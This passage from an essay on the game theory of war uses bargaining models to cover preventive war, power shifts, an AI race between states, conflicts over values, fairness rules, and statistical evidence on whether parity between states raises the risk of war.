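8w > 1 + 7.2v.

Suppose A and B are in dispute over a prize worth 10, and A's chance of winning a war is about to fall from 0.8 to 0.7. Fighting now is worth 6.4 to A and waiting is worth at most 6.04, so A attacks. Both sides would be better off with a permanent division that gave A between 64 and 84 percent of the prize. B would willingly promise A 70 percent forever, but after the shift A would accept 56 percent rather than fight, and nothing would stop B from cutting A's share to that level.

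Better information would not prevent this war, because A and B already agree about the odds. Fearon stresses that the declining side, here A, fears the peace it will later have to accept, and need not fear an attack. His example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Even if Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but controlling so much oil would have given it a great deal of bargaining power. A need not think B unusually greedy, since almost anyone in B's position would ask for more.

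### How far a side can decline before it fights

In this model, the stronger A is to begin with, the smaller the fall in its chances of victory that leads to war. If A starts with a 0.8 chance, a fall of more than 0.05 is enough. From 0.5 it takes more than 0.083, and from 0.2 more than 0.117. This is because B can compensate A only with this period's return. With a 0.8 chance of victory, A already expects 0.64 of that return from a war, so peace can add at most 0.36. Peace can add up to 0.6 if A's chance is 0.5, and up to 0.84 if it is 0.2.

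The example assumes that power shifts only once, that a war settles the dispute for good, that neither side minds risk, and that B has nothing to offer A except the prize. Its result also depends heavily on letting B make all the demands. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell lets the declining side, here A, make the offers. After the shift, A has to give B only what B would get by fighting and can keep everything saved by avoiding war. With the same numbers, A fights only if 8w > 2.8 + 7.2v.

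| A's chance of winning now | Fall that leads to war if B makes the demands | Fall that leads to war if A makes the offers | Growth in B's relative strength that would cause the smaller fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.033 | 0.283 | 15% |
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.333 | 9% |
| 0.2 | 0.117 | no fall is enough | 29% |

Powell derives a general rule that war follows when the growing side's payoff from fighting rises from one period to the next by more than the two sides together save by not fighting. In the example they save 2 out of 10, so when A makes the offers, only a collapse in A's position leads to war. The rule also covers first-strike advantages and the strategic ridge in Fearon's territorial model, because a side that does not strike first or hands over the ridge shifts power to its opponent.

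The special danger from dominant sides is weaker if both sides are patient, because one period's return is then a small part of what is at stake. As the sides come to value next period's returns almost as much as this period's, the fall that leads to war approaches 0.25 when A makes the offers, at any starting level high enough to allow a fall of that size, and zero when B makes the demands.

Parity regains some of its importance in the last column of the table, which uses the earlier formula for converting strength into a chance of winning, with m = 4. A very dominant A tolerates only a small fall in its chance of winning, but B has to grow a lot to cause even that, because the chances barely change when one side is far ahead. Measured by B's growth, the most easily provoked side has about a 0.7 chance of winning, and a side equal to its rival is provoked almost as easily.

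### Is it parity or the overtaking?

Organski, who argued that preponderance keeps the peace, also developed power transition theory, the best-known theory of changing power. He and Jacek Kugler set out its mature form in *The War Ledger* (1980). According to the theory, the strongest state upholds an international order that suits it. A much weaker state cannot challenge that order, and a satisfied state does not want to. Major war becomes likely when a challenger that is dissatisfied with the order has nearly caught up with the leading state and is overtaking it.

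Change is also dangerous in the bargaining model, but overtaking has no special role. A attacks if its chance of winning is set to fall from 0.8 to 0.74, although it would still be much the stronger side, yet there is no war if its chance falls from 0.53 to 0.47 and B becomes the favorite. The political scientist Jack Levy likewise notes that even a limited shift can erode the stronger state's bargaining leverage and lead it to use force. Kim and Morrow argue in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* (1992) that a predictable shift should affect demands in the same way whether it brings the rising state to 70, 100 or 130 percent of the declining state's capabilities.

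Wars might still cluster around the moment of overtaking, because steady growth in B's relative strength reduces A's chance of winning fastest when the two sides are equal. Suppose B's strength grows by 5 percent a period relative to A's, again with m = 4. A's chance of winning falls by about 0.01 a period when A is twice as strong, and by about 0.05 when the two are equal. If this explains the clustering, near-equality matters because the odds change faster then, and becoming the stronger side has no additional effect.

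The theories also disagree about who starts the war. Power transition theory expects the challenger to attack, but in the bargaining model a rising side does better to wait until it has finished growing. *Power Transition and Conflict Initiation* (Geller 1992) found that, among the strongest states, how the balance of power relates to who starts conflicts depends on differences in growth rates. This suggests that neither the level of power nor its rate of change is enough on its own to explain who attacks.

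Dissatisfaction is harder to explain because, as Kim and Morrow point out, a rational rising state would press for better terms as it grew and others would grant them, so grievances would never pile up. They also doubt that a power transition could cause a major war directly, because no state starts a war it expects to be long and bloody. In their view, transitions cause small wars, some of which spread when other powers join in. The First World War began with Austria's attack on Serbia, and the Second with Germany's attack on Poland. Their argument is persuasive about how the wars grew, but less so about grievances. In Powell's 1996 model, a side that is unsure how much war would hurt its opponent may concede too little, which can leave a gap between power and shares.

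### Slow shifts

Krainin (2015) shows that relatively slow shifts in power can also cause preventive war if they persist, and that the war may come only after a delay. This matters for the rise of great powers, about which a model that needs a sudden collapse seems to explain little, because economies rarely overtake each other in a year or two.

Suppose the sides value next period's returns at 0.98 of this period's, so that the whole prize is worth 50, and a war would reduce it to 40. A's chance of winning starts at 0.8 and falls by 0.05 each period. A could get 32 by fighting now. If the decline stopped after one period, B would have to receive at least 9.8, and a prize of 50 would easily cover both amounts. But after seven periods B's chance of winning will be 0.55, and fighting then will be worth 22 to B, or about 19 discounted to today. A's 32 and B's 19 add up to more than 50, so no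 peaceful sequence of deals can satisfy both, whoever makes the offers. A does not have to attack immediately, because it may first collect concessions while its chances are still good.

*Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992) notes that power shifts have only sometimes ended in war. One might expect many more wars if slow decline can cause them. The paper argues that declining authoritarian leaders have preferred preventive war, whereas no democracy had ever started one. So the model at most identifies a motive for war, and governments may have strong reasons not to act on it. The motive is also hard to measure. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* points out that a test needs data on the shifts leaders expected, not only on how power changed.

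In 1914, German leaders feared Russia's growing military power and expected a stronger Russia to push harder in the Balkans, which could have threatened Austria-Hungary's survival. Fearon thinks a Russian promise of restraint was so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. Even so, German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia. Fearon concludes that fear of decline made them more willing to risk war but probably did not cause the war by itself.

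### Keeping the peace during a shift

The rising side often has the most to gain from avoiding a preventive war. In the example where A's chance falls from 0.8 to 0.7, B gets only 1.6 from the war but would get 3.6 if it could compensate A for waiting.

One way is for B to grow more slowly. If A's chance fell by 0.025 in each of four periods, no single step would be large enough to make A fight. B can also give away some of the sources of its new strength. Fearon interprets the old European practice of compensation as an example of this, since a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals make gains too. Yet Krainin's result shows that a slower shift is not always safe, particularly if it continues for a long time and the sides are patient.

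The declining side could instead arm to keep up, but this may be too expensive. Powell shows that if both sides are very patient and their combined military spending takes a larger share of resources than war would destroy, at least one will prefer war. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship.

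B could also pay in advance. A needs 6.4 to stay at peace and can expect only 6.04, so an extra payment of 0.36 now would make up the difference. B cannot take this from the disputed prize, because it is already giving A all of this period's return. It would need other assets or a loan. The payment also has to be something B can't easily take back once it is stronger.

An outside guarantor, such as a court or an alliance, could hold B to its promises. For A to keep 70 percent of the prize forever, the penalty for breaking the deal has to exceed the 1.4 that B could gain by breaking it after the shift. This works only while the guarantor has power over B. A could get a similar result if it could commit itself to fight next period rather than accept worse terms, but that threat is hard to believe if fighting would by then be a mistake for A.

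Verification helps most when the shift in power results from a decision that a government can still reverse. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* contrasts Japan and Germany in the 1980s with Iran. The Japanese and German economies were catching up with America's, but neither country built a powerful military or nuclear weapons, and the United States never considered them security threats. Iran was not catching up economically, but a decision to build nuclear weapons would have transformed its position.

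Suppose A has a 0.8 chance of winning a war and holds 7.4 of a prize worth 10, and B could cut A's chance to 0.5 by arming. If A can see B arming in time, A will attack, and B will get 1.6 instead of the 2.6 it has now, so B does not arm and there is no war. If B can arm in secret, peace is worth 7.4 to A if B is not arming but only 4.34 if it is, while attacking now is worth 6.4. A therefore attacks if it thinks the chance that B is arming is more than about one in three, even though B may not be arming. Inspections can prevent such a war by keeping A's suspicion below that level.

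Knowing more does not always make peace more likely. Powell notes that Britain became surer of Hitler's aims after Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in 1939. It learned that it faced a government it was not willing to satisfy.

### The race for advanced AI

Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's argument to states competing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Delaney thinks a country that developed it alone would more likely than not gain a decisive advantage over every other country. No one could then punish that country for breaking its earlier promises, so rivals might attack before it gained the advantage, even if they would have been happy to share the benefits under an agreement they could rely on.

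A reader who had studied the question replied that the chance of a decisive advantage is below 10 percent. The reader argued that even with superintelligence, it would be hard to remove a rival's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

In the model, this disagreement can determine whether a rival attacks. Suppose two rivals are equal now, and A believes its chance of winning will fall to zero next period with probability q and otherwise stay at 0.5. If war destroys a fifth of all returns, A attacks when q is above one in six, so Delaney's estimate would justify an attack and the reader's would not. If war destroys half of all returns, q has to be above one in three. If it destroys four fifths, no value of q is high enough to make A attack. Nuclear weapons therefore weaken the case for attacking both by making a decisive advantage less likely and by making war more destructive.

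Other readers doubted that governments would see the danger this way. They expected advanced AI to look mostly like a harmless commercial product whose military uses spread gradually, as those of computers did. This is a serious objection, because preventive war requires leaders to expect a large shift in power while there is still time to stop it.

*Superpowers and AGI*, a study by Jacob Stokes for the Center for a New American Security, raised the possibility of strikes on Chinese data centers to keep China from being first to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most kinds of work (Wilkins 2026). According to the French site Developpez.com, Stokes also called this the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war. The Chinese site China.com ran the story under a headline that called the proposal extremely reckless. One think-tank report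 is not government policy, but it shows that the argument for preventive strikes has reached the policy debate in Washington.

A threat of attack might keep the peace if it persuaded both sides to slow down. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that states deter each other from racing by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects, with physical attack as a last resort. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that mutual deterrence could slow both sides but warns that it risks military escalation. If AI projects became well protected against cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. A strike would also have to do more than delay the rival by a few months, whereas in the model a war settles the matter permanently.

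Deterrence also requires each side to know what the other is doing. Delaney notes that satellites can reveal the size of a data center but not which algorithms run on it, and that developers may keep their best models secret. A government could then suspect a breakthrough that had not happened, just as a state may fear that its rival is secretly arming. Greater openness would probably help, although Delaney warns that a country might become more worried if it learned how far ahead its rival was.

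An AI race could also lead to war less directly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would worsen existing tensions and make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. The two governments could then go to war even if neither thought AI alone was worth fighting over.

A mutual slowdown is the remedy that best suits this case, because it takes effect before either side is too strong to be held to its word. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) suggests that countries could agree to a moratorium on superintelligence out of self-interest. If the winner did gain a decisive advantage, an outside guarantee would fail just when it was needed. Delaney proposes building the guarantee into the technology instead, with an AI system that would refuse to help its own country disempower others. Rivals would still need to confirm that the system was built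 this way and that its owners could not change it later.

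## How conflicts over values differ from conflicts over shares

Two governments might want advanced AI for much the same reasons, or each might want to use it to build a society that the other would hate. The models discussed so far treat these disputes alike. In most of them, whatever one side gains the other loses, and half the prize is worth half as much as the whole. These assumptions fit a dispute about money fairly well, but in a dispute over values, the effect of parity depends on how compatible the two sides' aims are.

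### Three ways for aims to conflict

Parties with different aims can sometimes trade. Suppose A and B disagree about a dam and about schools. A puts 0.8 of its weight on the dam and 0.2 on schools, and B does the reverse. If they fight, the winner decides both issues and each side loses 0.1, so at parity each side expects 0.4 from fighting. If A instead decides about the dam and B about schools, each gets 0.8.

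Both sides do better with this trade than by fighting, unless one of them has more than a 0.9 chance of winning. In that case, the stronger side will also want some say on the other issue. The trade can also work when both sides are very overconfident. When the sides were dividing a single prize, they could not settle if each put its own chance of winning at 0.65, but here both would refuse only if each put its own chance above 0.9. Parity therefore makes little difference when the sides care about different things.

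Some conflicts that seem hopeless still allow trades. In *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict*, representative samples of Israelis and Palestinians evaluated 256 possible peace deals, and both publics preferred 55 of them to the status quo. The most popular deals included freedom of movement, access to holy sites, prisoner releases and recognition of Israel as the nation state of the Jewish people. Israel is much stronger than the Palestinians, so the trades did not depend on equal power. But the publics do not negotiate, and a side that prefers a deal to the status quo may still think it could get more by fighting.

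Farmers and conservationists may want the same valley for different ends. If each group values land in proportion to its area, the baseline result holds, and power affects only how much land each group gets. But half the valley may be too small for the wildlife, and an irrigation system may need all of it. Suppose the whole valley is worth 1 to each side and a share of it is worth the square of that share, so half is worth only a quarter. If fighting lowers each side's payoff by 0.1, equally powerful rivals each expect 0.4 from fighting. Each would need 63 percent of the land to match that, so no division satisfies both.

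A division is possible only when one side has at least a 0.89 chance of winning, because the weaker side then expects almost nothing from a fight and will accept a small piece of land. In the earlier square-root example, by contrast, a small share was worth a lot and the bargaining range was widest at parity. Parity is therefore an obstacle to dividing a resource when partial success is worth little to either side.

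Two sides can compromise even when one opposes the other's plan. If A wants to drill an oil field and B wants no drilling, they can still agree on how much of it to drill. A deal is harder to reach if B also wants A to suffer. Suppose B counts each unit that A loses by fighting as a gain of three units for itself. At parity, if each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, B's payoff from fighting is 0.5 − 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.7 and A's is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. These add up to 1.1, which is more than the total of 1 they have to divide, so no deal can give both sides as much as they expect from fighting.

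If B is weak, it can do less damage. Suppose B has a 0.2 probability of winning, and fighting would make B lose 0.18 and A only 0.02. B's fighting payoff is then 0.08 and A's is 0.78, which leaves plenty of room for a deal. If the positions are reversed, B's fighting payoff is 1.32, so B would rather fight than receive the entire prize. Parity is worse here than dominance by A, which has no malice, but better than dominance by B, which does.

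Ideology may make ordinary disputes more like conflicts over values. Keels and Wiegand (2020), in *Mutually Assured Distrust*, argue that under extreme polarization, combatants come to see what the enemy gains from a concession as a loss in itself. Leaders who make concessions may also alienate supporters drawn by the ideology, which makes the leaders' promises less credible.

### Lotteries and turns

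Some prizes are worth nothing unless one side has the whole prize. With fighting costs of 0.1, B will give up such a prize without a fight only if A has at least a 0.9 chance of winning. Closer to parity, the sides have to share the prize in some other way to avoid a fight, such as by drawing lots or taking turns.

Powell pointed out that the loser of a lottery may decide to fight anyway. When the two sides are equally powerful, the loser of an even draw has nothing and can still get 0.4 by fighting, so it will accept the result only if the penalty for breaking it is more than 0.4.

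Now suppose A is stronger and the lottery gives it the same 0.8 chance it would have in a war. A loses the draw one time in five, and it would then take a penalty of more than 0.7 to stop A from fighting. The largest penalty an enforcer might need is therefore smallest when the sides are equally strong. Equal sides need a lottery more than unequal sides do, but they are also easier to hold to the result.

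When two sides take turns holding a prize, the holder is tempted to keep it each time its turn ends. Suppose the prize yields 1 per period, sides A and B each value next period's returns at 0.9 of this period's, and war would destroy a fifth of all returns. When A's turn ends, its future turns are worth about 4.7. If A refuses to hand over the prize and has an even chance of winning the resulting war, refusing is worth 4, so A hands it over without any outside enforcement. But if holding the prize raises A's chance of winning to 0.6, refusing is worth 4.8 and the arrangement collapses. Taking turns also fails if one side can do something irreversible, such as cutting down an old forest or demolishing a shrine.

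Scholars disagree about where indivisibility comes from. Powell cites Stacie Goddard, who argues that whether territory looks indivisible depends on how the sides justify their claims while bargaining. He also cites Ron Hassner, who argues that territory comes to look indivisible as a dispute drags on. If Hassner is right, a long stalemate between equals could leave them unable to divide a prize they might once have split.

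### Values that people refuse to sell

A lottery or a payment helps only if people are willing to consider it. *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) tested this willingness among 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. All opposed compromise on the issues in question. Some, whom Ginges and colleagues call moral absolutists, also rejected any trade, no matter how much their people would gain. Among the settlers, 46 percent did so over giving up land. Among the students, 54 percent did so over Jerusalem and the refugees' right of return, as did roughly four in five refugees over the right of return.

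Each participant read one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal, chosen at random. In one experiment, the basic version required Israel to give up 99 percent of the West Bank. The second version added a payment from the United States to Israel of $1 billion a year for a hundred years. Under the third, Israel would receive no payment, but the Palestinians would give up their claim to a right of return, which was sacred to them.

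For settlers and students who were not absolutists, the extra benefit reduced opposition to the deal, as a bargaining model would predict. Among absolutists it increased both anger and support for violent resistance. Absolutists again reacted worse in another experiment, where the benefit added to the settlers' deal was a life of peace and prosperity, free of war and terrorism, rather than money. In the bargaining model, the benefits of avoiding war are what make a deal possible.

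Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect. When Israel made one, the odds that an absolutist student would express intense anger and disgust fell by about half. When the Palestinians made one, the odds that an absolutist settler would strongly support a violent response fell by three quarters. Participants did not become more confident that the deal would succeed, so the concessions do not seem to have worked by making promises more credible.

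These were reactions to imaginary deals, and people risk nothing by answering a survey angrily. Ginges and colleagues note that in earlier laboratory studies, mostly of North American students, people gave up supposedly sacred values fairly easily. Their own participants had far more at stake. *What Sustains Wars* likewise warns that material incentives could backfire with devoted adversaries, but accepts that groups competing for power and resources may also do a good deal of ordinary calculation.

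Practical benefits were popular with the two publics who evaluated 256 deals. That seems to conflict with these findings, but the study covered whole populations, including many people who are not absolutists, and one of the popular elements, recognition of Israel as a Jewish nation state, was symbolic.

The experiments did not vary power, but they included settlers from the stronger side and refugees from the weaker one. Absolutists in both groups reacted in the same way, so refusing to sell a sacred value is not just a tactic of the weak. A rich side also can't simply buy off a poor one when a sacred value is at stake, which removes one advantage of dominance. Each side can instead offer a concession on something it holds sacred, much as the two parties traded the dam for the schools. This requires each side to have something sacred to concede, but not equal power.

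### Are ideological wars harder to settle?

If conflicts over values are harder to settle, wars over religion or ideology should end in agreement less often than other wars. Nilsson and Svensson report in *What We Know* that wars with religious aims tend to be longer and more intense, and to end in negotiated settlements less often. The share of government-rebel pairs in armed conflict that were fighting over a religious claim also rose from 3 percent in 1975 to 55 percent in 2015.

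Nilsson and Svensson (2021), in *The Intractability of Islamist Insurgencies*, compared civil wars over Islamist aims with other civil wars around the world. The Islamist wars were significantly less likely to end, and more likely to restart if they did. Nilsson and Svensson argue that this is because neither side can tell how much foreign support the other will receive, and they do not conclude that the rebels' aims rule out compromise. In *Jihadist Peace* (2026), they propose separating both rebels and governments from their international networks. If they are right, the obstacle is uncertainty about strength, which can also make disputes over oil or land harder to settle.

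Other findings from the same research program support this. Riksbankens Jubileumsfond's *Resolving Jihadists Conflicts?* reports that religion is rarely the main issue in negotiations and peace agreements, and that fourteen Islamist armed groups have formed political parties as part of a move to peaceful politics. The researchers conclude that these wars are "not intrinsically different" from others and attribute much of the difficulty to outsiders, including governments that treat the rebels purely as a terrorist threat.

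*Ideology and Revolution in Civil Wars* (Balcells and Kalyvas, 2025) compares Marxist rebellions with other civil wars. It covers 178 wars between 1944 and 2016, in 41 of which the main rebel group was revolutionary socialist. At any given point, these wars were 33 to 44 percent less likely to end than the others, depending on the factors controlled for. They were also deadlier on average, but this difference was no longer statistically significant after controlling for duration and other factors. *Rebels with a Cause* (Basedau, Deitch and Zellman, 2022), which examines conflicts from 1946 to 2017, also found that ideology made conflicts longer but had little effect on their intensity. Secular ideologies mattered more during the Cold War, and religious ones have mattered more since.

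Balcells and Kalyvas explain the length of the socialist wars mainly by the rebels' discipline, their ties to civilians and their use of guerrilla warfare. These rebels were no more likely than others to win, perhaps because the threat they posed led governments to strengthen themselves. An ideology could therefore prolong a war by bringing the two sides closer to parity, even if it did not make their aims harder to reconcile. An earlier paper, *Did Marxism Make a Difference?*, even found that Marxist civil wars were more likely than others to end in a negotiated compromise.

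All of these compare wars that differ in many other ways. In *Getting Religion Wrong*, Bormann, Cederman and Vogt (2024) ask what scholars should compare religious conflicts with when assessing the effect of religion. A religious war may last longer than the average war and still be no worse than an equally bitter dispute about language or secession.

Whether a settlement can be enforced may matter more than what the sides are fighting over. Walter, in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, found that between 1940 and 1990, 55 percent of wars between states ended in negotiated settlements, but only 20 percent of civil wars did. When an outside power agreed to enforce the terms of a civil war settlement, negotiations always succeeded, whatever the sides' goals, ideology or ethnicity. Without such a guarantor, they usually failed. Outside powers may prefer to guarantee agreements that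 were likely to succeed anyway, so this pattern probably overstates the effect of a guarantee. Still, it suggests that even bitter ideological enemies can often find terms that both would accept if someone else enforced them.

### When fairness rules disagree

Even with good enforcement, the sides have to choose one deal from the bargaining range. If each insists on a deal it considers fair, they may fail to agree even when many deals would be better for both than fighting. Power affects how likely this is because it determines how far apart the deals that common fairness rules would produce are.

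Suppose fighting would give A 0.6 of the prize's value and B 0.1, so settling saves 0.3. An equal split gives A 0.5, which is less than it would get by fighting. A rule of equal gains gives each side its fighting payoff plus half the saving, so A gets 0.75. If shares are proportional to strength, as measured by the fighting payoffs, A gets 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86. Now suppose fighting would give each side 0.35. Settling still saves 0.3, but all three rules give A 0.5.

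| Rule | A's share if fighting gives 0.6 and 0.1 | A's share if fighting gives 0.35 each |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Equal gains over fighting | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Proportional to strength | 0.86 | 0.50 |

In the unequal case, A can argue for proportional shares and B for equal gains, and both claims sound reasonable. A then demands 0.86 and B demands 0.25, which adds up to 1.11. If neither gives way, they fight and get 0.6 and 0.1, although either rule would have given both of them more. Equals don't have this dispute because both rules give them the same split. The bargaining range is 0.3 wide in both cases, so its width doesn't reflect this advantage of parity. People in bargaining experiments often favor an even split, and learning agents that follow different fairness rules can run into the same conflict.

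A's share under equal gains differs from its proportional share by the amount the sides save by settling, multiplied by the difference between A's proportional share and one half. In the example, this is 0.3 × 0.36, or about 0.11. The two rules therefore differ most when one side is much stronger and a fight would be very destructive. If fighting destroyed almost nothing, both rules would give each side roughly its fighting payoff, so the sides would have little reason to argue over which rule to use.

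Parity reconciles only those rules for dividing shares that depend on power. Two equally strong groups can still disagree if one has three times as many members and wants shares in proportion to population, or if one has lived on the land longer. Parity helps most when neither side can point to any other relevant difference.

Splitting the difference depends on both sides knowing what half means. This is obvious for a sum of money, but in a dispute over abortion, half of what each side wants could mean a time limit midway through pregnancy, a ban in half of the regions, or a ban that applies every other year. People on either side might find some of these no better than losing.

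The problem remains even if we can put numbers on what each side wants. Suppose that, in the example of the dam and the schools, A now cares about both equally, while B still puts 0.8 of its weight on schools. The sides are equally strong, and each would get 0.4 by fighting. They could meet halfway on both issues, which gives each 0.5. A could decide about the dam and B about the schools, which gives A 0.5 and B 0.8. Or A could decide about the dam and also get 23 percent of what it wants on schools, which gives each side about 0.62.

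B can defend giving each side one issue as an even division, and A can object that B gets far more of what it wants. A's objection assumes that 0.1 on A's scale is worth the same as 0.1 on B's. In a dispute over money, the money provides a common unit, but here each side's scale measures only how close the outcome comes to that side's ideal. If B says that schools matter ten times as much to it as anything matters to A, their relative power cannot show whether B is right.

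The Nash bargaining solution, which picks the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains over fighting, does not need a common unit. In this example it gives A about 0.58 and B 0.68, which differs from the earlier answers. Two equals who both want to be fair can therefore still disagree about what is fair, and neither has the power to impose its view.

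## Evidence from wars between and within states

The models disagree about parity because they make different assumptions, and two centuries of wars might show which are realistic. The statistical evidence is weak on whether evenly matched sides start more wars, but better on how long wars last. Parity seems to lengthen wars between states and shorten civil wars.

### Do equals go to war more often?

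By 1996 the findings on the outbreak of war were so inconsistent that Powell could cite support for five different conclusions. Randolph Siverson and Michael Tennefoss found that an even distribution of power was safer, while Woosang Kim and William Moul found that preponderance was. J. David Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey found that an even distribution was safer in the nineteenth century and more dangerous in the twentieth. Zeev Maoz found no significant relation, as did Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and David Lalman. Edward Mansfield found that war was least likely at both extremes, which resembles Fearon's prediction that moderate imbalances are the most dangerous.

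As Powell noted, these researchers ignored what each state already held. They also did not all ask the same question. Mansfield and the Singer team measured how concentrated power was among the leading states as a group. Power is highly concentrated in this sense even when two equal superpowers hold most of the world's power. Siverson and Tennefoss, like Moul, asked which conflicts escalated once they had begun.

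Studying only existing disputes can reverse the result, because a weak state will usually avoid a quarrel with a strong one unless it cares a great deal about the issue. Suppose that 1,000 equal pairs of states have 20 disputes, 6 of which lead to war, and 1,000 unequal pairs have 5 disputes, 3 of which lead to war. Someone who studies only the disputes will find that 30 percent escalate to war between equals and 60 percent between unequals, and will conclude that parity is safer, while someone who studies all pairs will find twice as many wars between equals. This selection effect may explain some of the disagreement, but not all of it, since Moul also started from disputes and found parity more dangerous.

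Looking only at wars is even less informative. In *State Development, Parity, and International Conflict*, Gibler (2017) credits Marc Hutchison with pointing out that most wars are fought between unequal states and coalitions. But most pairs of states are unequal. If there are 100 near-equal pairs and 900 unequal ones, and war breaks out in 2 percent of the near-equal pairs and 1 percent of the unequal ones, nine of the eleven wars will be between unequal states, even though near-equal pairs are twice as likely to fight. Lake and Wan note that most early research looked only at wars that had occurred, and that scholars saw how rare war is only when they included every pair of states that could have fought.

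Bremer (1992), in *Dangerous Dyads*, studied pairs of states from 1816 to 1965. Considered alone, rough equality of power went with a higher risk of war. When Bremer considered several factors together, the lack of an overwhelmingly stronger side still mattered, but it ranked fifth of six. Sharing a border came first, followed by the lack of an alliance, of an advanced economy and of democracy. Lacking an overwhelmingly stronger side is also a looser condition than parity, because it includes pairs in which one side is clearly, but not hugely, stronger.

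In *The Balance of Power and War*, a regression on data for 1816 to 2014 implies that a state with ten times its rival's capabilities has about 21 percent higher odds of starting a military confrontation than a state facing an equal. Being neighbors multiplies the odds by about 23, and having a major power in the pair multiplies them by about 3.

This first analysis seems to support the balance-of-power school, since stronger states start more confrontations. A second analysis of the same data leaves out who started each confrontation and finds fewer of them between states with very unequal power, which supports the other school. The author considers the two results contradictory and admits not knowing why they differ.

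Both results could be true, however. Suppose that over a long period two equals would each start 10 confrontations, while in a lopsided pair the strong side would start 9 and the weak side 3. The strong side starts more than its rival, but the lopsided pair has 12 confrontations in total and the equals have 20. The first analysis is about which side attacks and the second is about whether either does, so only the second tests whether parity makes conflict more likely. In that analysis, parity increases the likelihood of conflict by a negligible amount.

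Reed offers evidence about why near-equals might fight more. No dataset records what governments believed about each other, so Reed used a statistical model that lets the unexplained variation in outcomes differ between pairs of states. This variation was greatest when the two states were nearly equal in power, which Reed interprets as uncertainty between their governments. This is plausible, but researchers may also find conflicts between near-equals hard to predict for reasons unrelated to what the governments knew.

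### Size and the balance of power

When the balance of power between two states changes, the power of at least one of them has usually changed too. Hegre (2008), in *Gravitating toward War*, uses an analogy with gravity to explain why this matters. Large states have more reasons to get into conflicts and more means to fight them, and distance reduces the risk. Hegre reports that size and distance predict conflict better than any other factor in statistical studies of pairs of states, and that most studies don't properly account for size.

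Hegre finds that pairs of states with unequal power fight less, but that the risk of conflict still rises when only one state grows more powerful. Both can be true. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that doubling either state's power raises the risk by 50 percent, and that doubling the ratio of the stronger state's power to the weaker's lowers it by 20 percent. If the stronger state doubles its power, the risk is multiplied by 1.5 × 0.8, or 1.2. If the weaker state instead loses half its power, the ratio also doubles, but the risk is divided by 1.5 and multiplied by 0.8, which cuts it by almost half.

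Comparing pairs of states shows only that a lopsided pair is less likely to fight than an equal pair of similar size. So even if preponderance is safer than parity, a government can't conclude that it should arm until it is dominant.

### Do equals fight because they are equal?

Gibler argues that near-equality does not cause the conflicts associated with it. New states tend to appear in clusters, as they did in Spanish America in the early nineteenth century and in Africa around 1960. Neighbors that become independent at about the same time often have similar economies and armies. They may also have unsettled borders and weak governments, which could lead to conflict even if one neighbor were much stronger.

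States' capabilities also change little relative to one another, so pairs of states that start out equal tend to stay equal. Their equality continues to coincide with conflict long after independence. Gibler tested this explanation with several measures of the conditions in which states entered the international system. Each measure alone eliminated the statistical relationship between parity and the start of militarized disputes from 1816 to 2001. Gibler found no relationship between parity and war in the same period.

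This seriously challenges the view that parity makes war more likely to break out. If Gibler is right, strengthening one of two equal neighbors would not help prevent a war over their border. Bremer's analysis accounted for whether states were neighbors, but neighbors that became independent together may differ from other neighbors in ways that a shared border does not capture.

However, the stability of power differences also makes Gibler's own explanation hard to confirm. If a pair's balance of power hardly changes, researchers can't observe the same two states both as equals and as unequals. They have to compare different pairs, which differ in many other ways, so it is difficult to separate any effect of parity from the effects of geography and history. The results show that the evidence for an effect is fragile, but they don't rule one out.

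### How badly the data measure power

Most studies of pairs of states use the Composite Indicator of National Capability, which averages a state's share of the world total on six measures: military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, energy consumption, total population and urban population. Two states can have the same score for different reasons. Suppose A has 10 percent of the world's total population and urban population but only 2 percent of each of the other four measures, while B has 3 percent of the first two and 5.5 percent of each of the other four. Both score about 4.7 percent, although B spends nearly three times as much on its military. Iron and steel production is zero in more than half of the yearly entries, so it can't distinguish between those states.

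Even a perfect measure of capability would not show how likely each side is to win. Researchers who study power transitions often treat two states as equal once the weaker has 80 percent of the stronger's capabilities. Under the earlier formula for converting strength into a chance of winning, the stronger state would then have a 0.56 chance if m = 1 and a 0.71 chance, which is far from even, if m = 4.

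Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, found that the standard capability ratio is barely better than random guessing at predicting who prevails in militarized disputes. A measure that sorts pairs of states badly can hide a real effect. Suppose half of all pairs are equal in power and have a 2 percent risk of war, while the rest are lopsided and have a 1 percent risk. If a measure puts only 60 percent of each kind in the right group, the risks will appear to be 1.6 and 1.4 percent. Actual parity could therefore be much more strongly related to war than measured parity is.

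Carroll and Kenkel used machine learning to build a better measure from the same six components. It estimates the likely outcome of a dispute between two particular states, rather than weighting the components equally. This is much closer to what parity means in the bargaining models, and it predicts outcomes about ten times as well as the capability ratio. When Carroll and Kenkel substituted it in 18 earlier analyses that controlled for power, most fit the data better.

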